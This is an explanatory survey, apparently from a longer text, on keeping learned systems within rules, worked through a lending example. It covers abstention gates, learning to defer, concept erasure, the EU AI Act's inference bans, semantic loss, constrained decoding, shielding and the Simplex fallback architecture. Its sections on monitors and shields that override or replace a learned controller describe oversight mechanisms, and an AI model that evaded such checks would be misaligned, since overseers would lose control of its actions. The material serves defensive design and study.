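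The models kept answering almost every question across penalties from 0.1 to 100, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold from outside, using the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But the stated confidence was too high, so the threshold let through too many wrong answers and all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining.

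There is some evidence that a model's confidence affects its behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below about 39%. This threshold is usable, but it is low and nobody chose it. More reasoning doesn't seem to help models abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that extra training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average.

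Training aimed directly at the threshold works better. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for following an accuracy target that the user writes into the prompt. Earlier attempts had failed, which they attribute to a step that rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers and so removes most of the difference between mild and severe penalties. After they removed that step and limited the largest penalties, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. At the 0.9 target, accuracy still fell nine points short on average. A lender that needs 90% would have to check the result on its own files and probably keep a separate gate.

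### Unfamiliar cases

All these gates rely on the model's confidence, which can be high for the wrong reason. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection* from *novelty rejection*. A case is ambiguous if the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has, for instance because some applicants repay and others with nearly identical files do not. More training data will not settle such cases. A case is novel if it is unlike anything in the training data. The network might still assign 0.95 to "income stable" for a payslip from a country it has never seen payslips from, and Chow's rule would accept the inference.

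A novelty gate can run before the model as a separate filter, since it only compares the new input with old ones. It works with any model and makes it easy to see why a case was stopped, but it doesn't account for where the model tends to go wrong. An ambiguity gate needs the model's output and is only as good as the confidence score it uses. Hendrickx and colleagues also describe an integrated design, in which training produces the predictor and the gate as one model. This design can perform better, but it takes more work to build, and an outsider can no longer tell the two parts apart.

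In NeSy-HAIC, the framework proposed by Scaraggi and colleagues, the ante hoc delegator handles rejection for novelty and the post hoc delegator handles rejection for ambiguity. Both can also use the shared store of rules. In a semi-autonomous driving example, one rule hands control to the machine when the driver's fatigue passes a limit, and another could hand it back when the camera system is faulty. In a security alert example, the post hoc delegator could use information about an analyst's expertise and current workload. A lender might likewise write a rule that sends every contested default to an officer, whatever the network's confidence.

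Scaraggi and colleagues propose NeSy-HAIC but report no experiment with it, and they describe the use of symbolic knowledge in delegators as largely unexplored. The closest evidence they cite comes from CoDoC, a medical system that uses a predictive model's confidence to choose between the model's reading of an image and a clinician's. For breast cancer and tuberculosis, CoDoC correctly cleared more healthy patients than clinicians working alone did, and clinicians had fewer images to read.

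### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the officer as a fixed cost. But officers also make mistakes, and more on some kinds of file than on others. *Learning to defer* takes this into account by training the gate on the person's record as well as the model's. The best rule, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set it out, is to defer when the person's chance of being right on this case is at least as high as the probability of the model's likeliest class. An officer who gets 85% of such files right should take over the applicant whose likeliest class has probability 0.64, and one who gets 60% right should not. The rule can also send an officer a case on which the model is quite sure, if the officer is surer still. (The file could go to a rule-based fallback instead of a person, and some systems defer on a single symbol at a time.)

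Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train such a gate from nothing more than samples of the expert's past decisions. The network gets one extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary classes, and the outputs together add up to 1. The loss on each training case is

−log q(correct class) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer).

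Training therefore always raises the output for the correct class, but it raises "defer" only on cases that the expert got right. If the true probabilities are 0.64 for "not eligible" and 0.36 for "eligible", and the officer is right with probability 0.85, these three numbers add up to 1.85. The loss is lowest when the outputs equal the three numbers divided by that total, which gives 0.35 for "not eligible", 0.19 for "eligible" and 0.46 for "defer". The output for "defer" is the largest, so the network defers, as the best rule requires.

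Madras and colleagues (2017) found in *Predict Responsibly* that learning to defer was more accurate than plain rejection at every deferral rate in experiments with simulated decision-makers, because the model adapted to the strengths and weaknesses of the decision-maker who received the deferred cases. But a person's accuracy can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Their own method feeds the person's recent correct and incorrect decisions into the gate, which can then send fewer cases to someone whose accuracy is dropping. It beat standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts.

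In lending, the gate is also hard to train, because training it requires knowing whether the officer's decisions were right. An applicant whom the officer refused never gets the chance to repay, so the lender finds out about bad approvals but seldom about bad refusals.

### How well people and AI do together

Deferral is meant to make a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone. The broadest check of whether it does is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They searched systematically for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, which gave 370 effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of the individual results. Scaraggi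 and colleagues, who cite the work, count the 370 effect sizes as experiments.

People working with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. Compared with whichever was better alone, they did worse, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results varied greatly depending on which was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

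Their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, few of which were in the earlier analysis. It again found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes support the second result. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited just 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the effects.

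Neither analysis tests deferral directly. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance, since the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this was an exploratory correlation. The findings give the lender a reason to be wary of showing officers the 0.36 when they receive a file. An officer who sees the figure is in the position that most of these experiments studied, while one who judges the file without it is closer to what learning to defer assumes. In both cases, sending officers the files that are hard for the model lowers accuracy if the officers do worse than the model on those files.

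### Inferences from ordinary text

Showing that an inference is reliable does not answer the objection that it should not be drawn at all, and language models can now draw such inferences cheaply. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer attributes such as location, age, sex and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. The clues were often slight. For example, a commenter who complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" was probably in Melbourne, where drivers make this right turn from the left lane. Removing names and places with a standard anonymisation tool reduced accuracy but left much of it intact.

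People chose the correct answers for this test after reading the profiles, so the score partly measures agreement with their guesses. A 2024 follow-up from the same group, on photographs without people in them, reported accuracy of up to about 78% and found that more capable models did better. All these models are now old, and current ones may score higher.

### Three depths of prohibition

Suppose the lender forbids any inference about trade union membership. At its shallowest, the ban only stops the system from stating such an inference. An output filter can enforce this, and so can training a chatbot to refuse questions about membership. But a model that never mentions union membership may still give union members lower scores.

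A stricter policy forbids the system from computing the conclusion. In a rule base, the lender can delete the symbol "union member" and every rule that uses it. The policy can also be written as a rule, for instance that no credit decision may use a symbol from the health vocabulary. Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination*, want people to be able to write such privacy and usage constraints in a form that a program can interpret and check for compliance. They offer a research agenda and ask how far technology can go when a provider ignores the constraints. Even if the lender is honest, deleting a symbol from the rules does not stop the neural network from computing union membership in its hidden layers.

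The most thorough way to prohibit an inference is to remove the information it needs. Removing the "union member" field is not enough if the bank statement shows a monthly payment to a union. Even without that payment, the system may be able to infer membership from the combination of employer, job title and postcode.

### Concept erasure

*Concept erasure* tries to remove the information inside the network. The network turns each file into an internal list of numbers before it reaches a conclusion. An engineer who has files labelled by union membership can compute the average list for members and the average list for everyone else. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the engineer subtracts from every list the part that lies along that direction. Afterwards both groups have the same average.

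Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that when the averages are equal, and only then, no linear classifier (one that only adds up weighted numbers) can achieve a lower training loss than one that ignores the list. They also give a formula that makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average change to the lists.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose two of the numbers are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for union members and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for everyone else, with each pair equally common within its group. Both groups average (0, 0), and a logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, gives everyone the same score. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every member and −1 for everyone else. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear and could learn a similar calculation.

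Other methods try to block more powerful classifiers by training the network against an adversary, a second classifier trained to recover the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that even when the adversary did no better than chance during training, a new classifier trained afterwards could predict the attribute well above chance. The adversary's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information has been removed.

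Erasure also has drawbacks. The lender has to collect union membership for some applicants to remove it for all of them. If most members work in two industries, erasing membership also removes some information about the industry, which the lender may have good reason to consider. Erasure leaves the original file and the training data unchanged, and deleting the training data is a separate problem.

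### Legal limits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some inferences. One ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Another covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This second ban does not cover the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets or some police work. Because both bans concern what a system is used to infer, a company probably could not comply by computing the result and hiding it from users.

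The bans are narrow. The emotion ban applies only in workplaces and schools, so it would not stop a lender from inferring nervousness from an applicant's voice, though the Act places other duties on such systems. The European Commission's guidelines also limit the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data, which excludes written text. A language model can guess someone's politics from Reddit comments, and neither ban covers this. Any limit would have to come from other law, mainly data protection law.

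Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that data protection law does too little to protect people from inferences, because it gives them more control over the data they provide than over what others conclude from it. Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences: those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. For example, a lender that inferred "income stable" from the letterhead on a payslip would have to justify using the letterhead as evidence. A calibrated score would address only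 the reliability requirement.

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) find more protection in the existing law. They argue in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* that the legal duty to keep personal data accurate does, and should, extend to opinions about people. If they are right, an applicant can already contest a badly founded "not eligible" as inaccurate data. But this duty does not help the customer whose bank has correctly inferred that she is pregnant. She objects to the bank making the inference at all, which the first two of Wachter and Mittelstadt's requirements address directly.

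## Keeping outputs within stated rules

A conclusion that passes the gate can still break the lender's policy, under which nobody with a prior default is eligible. Suppose the lender uses a network that outputs "eligible" and "prior default" side by side, instead of deriving the first from the second with rules. For one applicant, it gives "eligible" a probability of 0.7 and "prior default" 0.4. For the next, it may well give both a high probability.

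The lender can apply this policy as a soft constraint during training or as a hard constraint at run time. Marra and colleagues describe soft constraints as encouraging compliance and hard constraints as enforcing it. Training weighs the penalty for violating a soft constraint against accuracy on past files, so compliance on a new file isn't guaranteed. A hard constraint holds for every output, even when the applicant is unlike any in the training data.

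### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined a penalty that works with any rule in true/false logic. For a rule α and network outputs p, the *semantic loss* is, up to a constant factor,

L(α, p) = −ln Σ_{w: α holds in w} ∏_{i true in w} pᵢ × ∏_{j false in w} (1 − pⱼ).

If the symbols are independent, the sum is the probability that the rule holds. It is a weighted model count, as in DeepProbLog. For this applicant, the probability of breaking the rule is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the rule holds with probability 0.72 and the loss is −ln 0.72 ≈ 0.33. The training program multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

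The derivatives are 0.4/0.72 = 0.56 for "eligible" and 0.7/0.72 = 0.97 for "prior default". Training lowers both readings, but it lowers "prior default" more because the reading for "eligible" is higher. If the applicant really has a default, this step makes the network worse at detecting it, and only a label on the file can correct the error.

Xu and colleagues prove that this is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a few axioms. For example, making a rule stricter can never lower the loss, and a network that is certain of a permitted output has no loss. Two equivalent wordings of a rule always get the same loss, which the fuzzy operators in Logic Tensor Networks do not guarantee.

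The penalty needs no labels, so a network can also learn from unlabelled data. When Xu and colleagues labelled only 100 of the MNIST digits, adding the rule that each image shows exactly one digit raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But a simpler penalty that only rewards confident predictions reached 96.3%, so the rule probably contributed little of the gain.

The rule mattered more when the outputs had to fit together. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing, by predicting yes or no for each connection. Without the penalty, it got 86% of the individual connections right, but only 7% of its outputs formed a valid path. With the penalty, 70% of outputs were valid paths, and the share of exactly correct paths rose from 5.6% to 28.5%. In another task, a network predicted how people would rank four kinds of sushi,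 and the penalty raised the share of valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%. Even with the penalty, 30% of the paths and nearly half of the rankings were invalid.

### Excluding forbidden outputs

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the last layer of a network with one that cannot output a violation. It computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x),

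where q is the network's probability for the complete output y, c is 1 if the rule permits y and 0 if it does not, and Z is the total probability of all permitted outputs. This is ordinary conditioning on the rule being true. For the applicant with readings of 0.7 and 0.4, Z is 0.72:

| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible only | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Prior default only | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.25 |
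| Both | 0.28 | 0 |

Here the most likely output was already permitted. If the reading for "prior default" had been 0.6, the most likely output would have been "both", at 0.42, which the rule forbids. After conditioning on the rule, the most likely output would be "eligible only", at 0.28/0.58 = 0.48. The layer would approve the applicant and report no default, although the network had given default a probability of 0.6. This output satisfies the rule because the rule only requires the two symbols to be consistent with each other, not true.

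The lender can partly fix this, because c may also depend on the input. In the grid task, Ahmed and colleagues used this to restrict paths to connections in the given grid. A lender with certified court records could exclude "eligible" whenever the certified field shows a default, regardless of the network's reading.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer to semantic loss on the two tasks above and a third. In the third task, a network receives a map from the game Warcraft II and must output the lowest-weight route across a 12 × 12 grid. Each cell below shows the percentage of outputs that were exactly correct, then the percentage that were valid.

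| Method | Grid paths | Sushi rankings | Warcraft routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5.6 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 2.7 | 55.0 / 56.9 |
| Semantic loss | 28.5 / 75.2 | 15.0 / 69.8 | 59.4 / 61.2 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6 / 100 | 20.8 / 100 | 78.2 / 100 |

Their figures for semantic loss are somewhat higher than those Xu and colleagues reported. On the Warcraft maps, the penalty raised the share of valid routes by only four percentage points. The layer's lead in exact answers may come from enforcing the rules, from representing correlations between outputs that the other two methods treat as independent, or from both.

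*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) introduces another hard-constraint layer and tests it on Warcraft maps, separating the effect of training from the effect of enforcement. Adding the layer to a finished network, with no retraining, raised the share of valid routes from 62.5% to 100% and the share of cheapest routes from 59.7% to 78.3%. When a network was trained with the layer but run without it, only 60.5% of its routes were valid. The network had not learned to follow the rule, so nearly all the benefit came from enforcement at run time. A lender could therefore add a hard rule to a network it already uses, but would lose the protection as soon as someone switched the layer off.

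CASPER was designed for problems too large for exact conditioning. It sets the symbols one at a time, in an order the user chooses. A program also rules out in advance any early choice that would leave a later symbol with no permitted value. At run time, the layer keeps the network's highest-scoring value for each symbol if the earlier choices permit it, and otherwise takes the most likely permitted value.

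The order in which the layer settles the labels can therefore decide the outcome. For the applicant with readings of 0.7 for "eligible" and 0.6 for "prior default", a layer that starts with "eligible" accepts it and must then report no default. If it starts with "prior default" instead, it accepts that label and must refuse the applicant. A cautious lender would settle "prior default" first, even though "eligible only" is the more likely of the two permitted outputs.

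Konathala and colleagues report that on 30 × 30 maps, all of CASPER's routes were valid, compared with 6.4% of the plain network's. The other exact methods exceeded a limit of five seconds per training example. (The semantic probabilistic layer also exceeded this limit on 12 × 12 maps, which Ahmed and colleagues had completed in 2022, so the comparison depends partly on the time allowed.) But only 12.1% of CASPER's routes were optimal, so a method can follow the rule perfectly and still perform poorly on the task. The advance work can also take exponentially longer as more symbols depend on each other.

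### Constrained decoding

A language model writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The lender might want the model to write each decision as a record with fixed fields, so that other software can read it. *Constrained decoding* guarantees the format as follows:

1. A developer describes the permitted outputs in a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text.
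2. A program turns the grammar into an automaton, which keeps track of the current position in the record and lists the tokens that may come next.
3. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
4. The decoder sets the probability of every token not on the list to zero.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
6. It picks a token, the automaton moves to its next position, and the process repeats from step 3.

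This can give quite different results from conditioning, because the decoder renormalises at each token instead of once for the whole output. If a permitted output Y has T tokens, its probability becomes P(Y)/(Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T), and the Z values differ from one output to another.

Suppose a model starts a decision with "approve" 60% of the time and "refuse" 40% of the time. After "approve", it continues with "subject to a guarantor" with probability 0.9 and "in full" with probability 0.1. After "refuse", it gives "prior default" as the reason with probability 0.9 and some other reason with probability 0.1. The lender's record format allows only "approve in full" and "refuse, prior default". (Each phrase counts as one token here.)

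| Output | Model alone | Conditioned on the format | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve in full | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Refuse, prior default | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Outputs outside the format | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder removes nothing at the first token, because both possible first words can begin a permitted record. Once the model has written "approve", the only permitted continuation is "in full". The decoder therefore outputs "approve in full" 60% of the time, although the model alone would do so only 6% of the time.

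*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes grammar-aligned decoding, a group of methods that approximate the conditioned probabilities instead. They use repeated sampling because computing those probabilities exactly is intractable for realistic outputs.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that constrained decoding cannot make the correct answer less likely if the model's reasoning stays the same and the format permits that answer. Every Z is at most 1, so dividing by them cannot lower the probability. The example is consistent with this result. If the correct answer is to refuse, its probability rises from 0.36 to 0.40, but the probability of a wrong answer in the right format rises much more, from 0.06 to 0.60. Without the constraint, most of the failures would have been malformed records, which the lender's software would have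 rejected and sent to an officer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of the same outcome in small models and calls it "wrong answer, valid schema".

A grammar can also impose rules on the content of a record. It can forbid "approve" in any record that lists a prior default, but only if the default field comes before the decision. If the decision comes first, the decoder will instead force the default field to "no" after every approval, just as CASPER would.

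### The dispute over formats and reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that language models reasoned worse when required to use a format. They tested models that are now old, comparing free text with structured formats such as JSON, which stores data in named fields. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode, a setting that ensures valid JSON. They found that it had put the answer field before the reason field every time, so it had answered before reasoning.

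Other results in the same work were less negative. JSON mode helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, which Tam and colleagues attribute to the smaller range of possible answers. With a newer feature that enforced a full schema, GPT-4o mini scored lower than in free text on school mathematics (91.7% against 94.6%) but higher on the last-letter task (86.1% against 83.1%). Those differences are no larger than the variation between differently worded prompts.

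According to Nguyen and colleagues, dottxt, which develops constrained decoding software, argued in a 2024 rebuttal that the comparisons were unfair. One difficulty is that a format can affect a model both through the instructions in the prompt and through the decoder that then enforces it.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it in the decoder by running the same prompts with and without enforcement. Across six open-weight models, they attribute an average accuracy loss of 3.9 percentage points to the request and 1.6 to the decoder. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these showed it with the request alone. The models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and put the answer into the format in a second pass.

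Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no performance when Lee and colleagues only asked them to use a format. Enforcing a format could still lower scores sharply. GPT-5.4 nano's score on competition mathematics fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced XML, but rose by two points when it enforced JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues found no harm from the decoder in tests of eleven open models. In one experiment, each of six models reasoned freely about the last-letter task, and a second model then extracted the answer. Constraining the extraction step raised accuracy by about three to six points for every model. Part of the gain came from the constraint ruling out some impossible answers as well as bad formatting.

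These results differ partly because the two teams score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, so enforcement improves the score just by fixing the format. Lee and colleagues try to recover correct answers from badly formatted outputs, so fixing the format raises the score little. The first measure matters more to a lender whose software rejects malformed records, while the second is better for judging whether a constraint harms reasoning.

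*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) disagrees more directly. In its tests of three models, the request's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.4. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Three models are too few to overturn the average that Lee and colleagues found, but the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

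Model size may matter too. *The Constraint Tax* argues that for models with fewer than three billion parameters, producing the format can be a substantial part of the problem, and that a rigid schema leaves them little room to write down intermediate steps. A lender could reduce the risk by letting its model reason in free text and constraining only the final record. The lender would still need to test the model it intends to run on its own files, comparing accuracy with and without enforcement.

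### Shielding

When a system's outputs are actions, checking each one separately may not be enough, because an action that is harmless in itself can make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error.

Suppose an agent at the lender pays out loans under a safety rule that the account balance must never fall below zero. Each loan takes £2,000 from the account today and another £2,000 tomorrow, and at least £1,000 in repayments comes in between. If the account holds £2,000, the agent can make today's payment, but there may be only £1,000 to cover tomorrow's. A filter that checked only today's balance would allow the loan.

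A shield blocks it because a program has worked out the consequences in advance:

1. A designer writes the safety rule in a logic that can describe sequences of events, with terms such as "never" and "until".
2. The designer supplies a model of the environment, which lists the possible situations and everything that each action might lead to. It needs to cover only what matters for the rule, in this case balances, payments due and repayments.
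3. The program marks every situation that breaks the rule. It then marks every situation in which all the available actions could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more.
4. An action is safe if none of its possible results is marked.

In this example, a new loan is safe only if the account holds at least £3,000 and no other instalment is due. At run time, the shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check the agent's choice and replace an unsafe one. Either way, the agent can choose any safe action and, unlike with a fallback, stays in control afterwards.

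A shield can also work during training. Without one, an agent that learns by trial and error would have to overdraw the account to discover that it should not. Marra and colleagues consider this protection especially important when mistakes have physical or social consequences, and point out that software actions can have them too.

#### Probabilistic shields

The £3,000 limit is enough only if the repayment always arrives. If it arrives on only 95% of days, a shield that guards against every possibility must require £4,000. A probabilistic shield calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above a chosen threshold. At £3,000, a new loan has a 5% chance of overdrawing the account, so a shield with a 10% threshold would allow it and one with a 1% threshold would block it.

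The designer has to choose the period as well as the limit. If the agent makes ten such loans at separate times, each with an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one overdraft is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A limit on each action can therefore permit a high total risk. Calculating the risk over a longer period avoids this problem, but Marra and colleagues note that looking further ahead can require much more computation.

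### What the guarantees assume

Semantic loss does not guarantee that any particular output will satisfy a rule. The other methods guarantee that outputs or actions satisfy a formal rule, but the guarantee protects the lender only if the rest of the system matches the assumptions behind the rule.

A shield depends on accurate information about the current situation. If the balance it receives is an hour old, it may allow a payment that the account can no longer cover. Output layers and constrained decoding need no such information to keep an output within the rule, but they do not check whether the output is true. A misread payslip can lead to an approval that is wrong but consistent with the rule. The network may also have learned an unintended meaning for "prior default", so that the layer enforces a different rule from the one the lender wrote.

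A shield also depends on its model of the environment. The model above includes repayments and loan instalments but not fraud, so a thief with a stolen password could empty the account even if the agent never took an action that the shield classifies as unsafe. Rules about the output alone do not need such a model, because they do not cover what happens after the system releases the output.

All these methods rely on the written rule being the right one. The rule "the balance must never fall below zero" does not stop the agent from paying the wrong person, and an agent that never lends also satisfies it. A rule can also be too strict. Suppose the lender's officers have always overlooked defaults repaid long ago. A hard rule against "eligible" together with "prior default" would make the correct output for those applicants impossible. Nguyen and colleagues' proof would also no longer apply,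 because it requires the correct answer to be among the permitted ones. A soft constraint may suit a rule with unwritten exceptions, because enough past approvals of such applicants could outweigh the penalty.

Marra and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees about individual components extend to a complete system. When a full guarantee cannot be achieved, they suggest bounding the probability of a violation, certifying only some components, or limiting the guarantee to stated conditions. For example, the lender could rely on its shield only when the bank has confirmed the balance within the last minute, and otherwise hold all payments.

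## Handing a decision over to explicit rules

A shield blocks single actions but leaves the learned system in control. The lender may sometimes want to have a fallback make a decision instead of the network, such as the checklist that uses only certified documents. This requires a way to monitor the situation, a condition for switching to the fallback, the fallback, and a condition for returning to the network.

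### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first developed these parts for machines that move. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture* in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple controller that engineers have proved safe. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and the simple one takes over before the machine reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, treats this as a general technique for combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. Methods that monitor a controller in use and step in when necessary are called *run-time assurance*.

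*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the simple controller, starting from that state, keeps every future state recoverable too. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s is not in a recoverable state, even though it has not hit anything yet.

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. The monitor checks the gap every 0.1 s, and at constant speed the car covers 2 m between checks. The monitor therefore leaves the learned controller in charge only if the gap is at least 42 m, so that at least 40 m will remain at the next check. If the gap is now 42.5 m, the controller may continue. At the next check the gap is 40.5 m, the brakes take over, and the car stops with half a metre to spare. A monitor that waited for the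 gap to fall below 40 m would let the car continue at 40.5 m, leaving only 38.5 m at the next check.

The threshold depends on the assumed acceleration and braking. If the learned controller can accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the threshold rises to about 43.2 m. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, it is 52 m, so a monitor set to 42 m would switch too late.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to build the switching condition for more complicated machines. An engineer can shrink the recoverable region by the greatest distance the machine could move in one step, simulate the proposed action for one step, or compute every state the machine could reach in that step.

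### A test on a physical robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applied Simplex to a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path, as a robot delivering parcels along a pavement would. The fallback was a simple geometric path-following controller with a slower and a faster setting, of which the slower had the larger recoverable region.

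They computed the recoverable regions in advance for different path curvatures, which took about 100 minutes per setting. At run time, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead, looks up the matching regions and checks whether the robot's predicted position and heading lie inside them. This took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, with 50 available between decisions.

Predicting one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs of a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation. In these runs, the path-following program, rather than a learned controller, served as both the main controller and the fallback, and an injected fault reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. On the physical robot, again with injected faults, one step was far too short. The table combines the results for three fallback arrangements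 (each setting alone, and both together) on three circular tracks.

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation from path | Takeovers by the fallback | Breaches of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the real robot drifted further than predicted. Looking further ahead compensates for this, but Jäger and colleagues chose the look-ahead distance by experiment. Their proof covers the robot described by the equations, so the evidence that the real robot is safe comes from those tests.

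Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network, trained to imitate a person's driving, drive the robot around an urban test track. With a look-ahead of 12 steps, the fallback took over three times in three runs, never for more than 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the track, which they attribute to jumps in the path data. The result is encouraging, but three runs are too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

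### Needless switching and rapid alternation

A cautious monitor will sometimes override a controller that was about to act correctly. In one of the circular tests, the robot's navigation software recalculated the path, the estimated curvature jumped, and the fallback took over unnecessarily for one step. Estimating the curvature from more points along the path smooths out such noise but also makes the monitor more likely to miss a sharp bend.

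Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, faced the same trade-off with a rover in a corridor about two metres wide. Their monitor limits the rover's speed as it approaches an obstacle and stops it if it comes too close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They chose smaller, less cautious safety zones at the sides because larger ones would have caused many false stops. They could accept the smaller zones because the network normally drove at no more than 1 m/s.

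Using the same threshold to leave and re-enter the learned mode can cause another fault. A machine near that threshold can switch controllers at every step, which can itself make it unstable. The usual remedy is a stricter condition for returning than for leaving. Nesti and colleagues also balanced a pendulum upright and computed an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback is expected to recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when it drops below 0.1.

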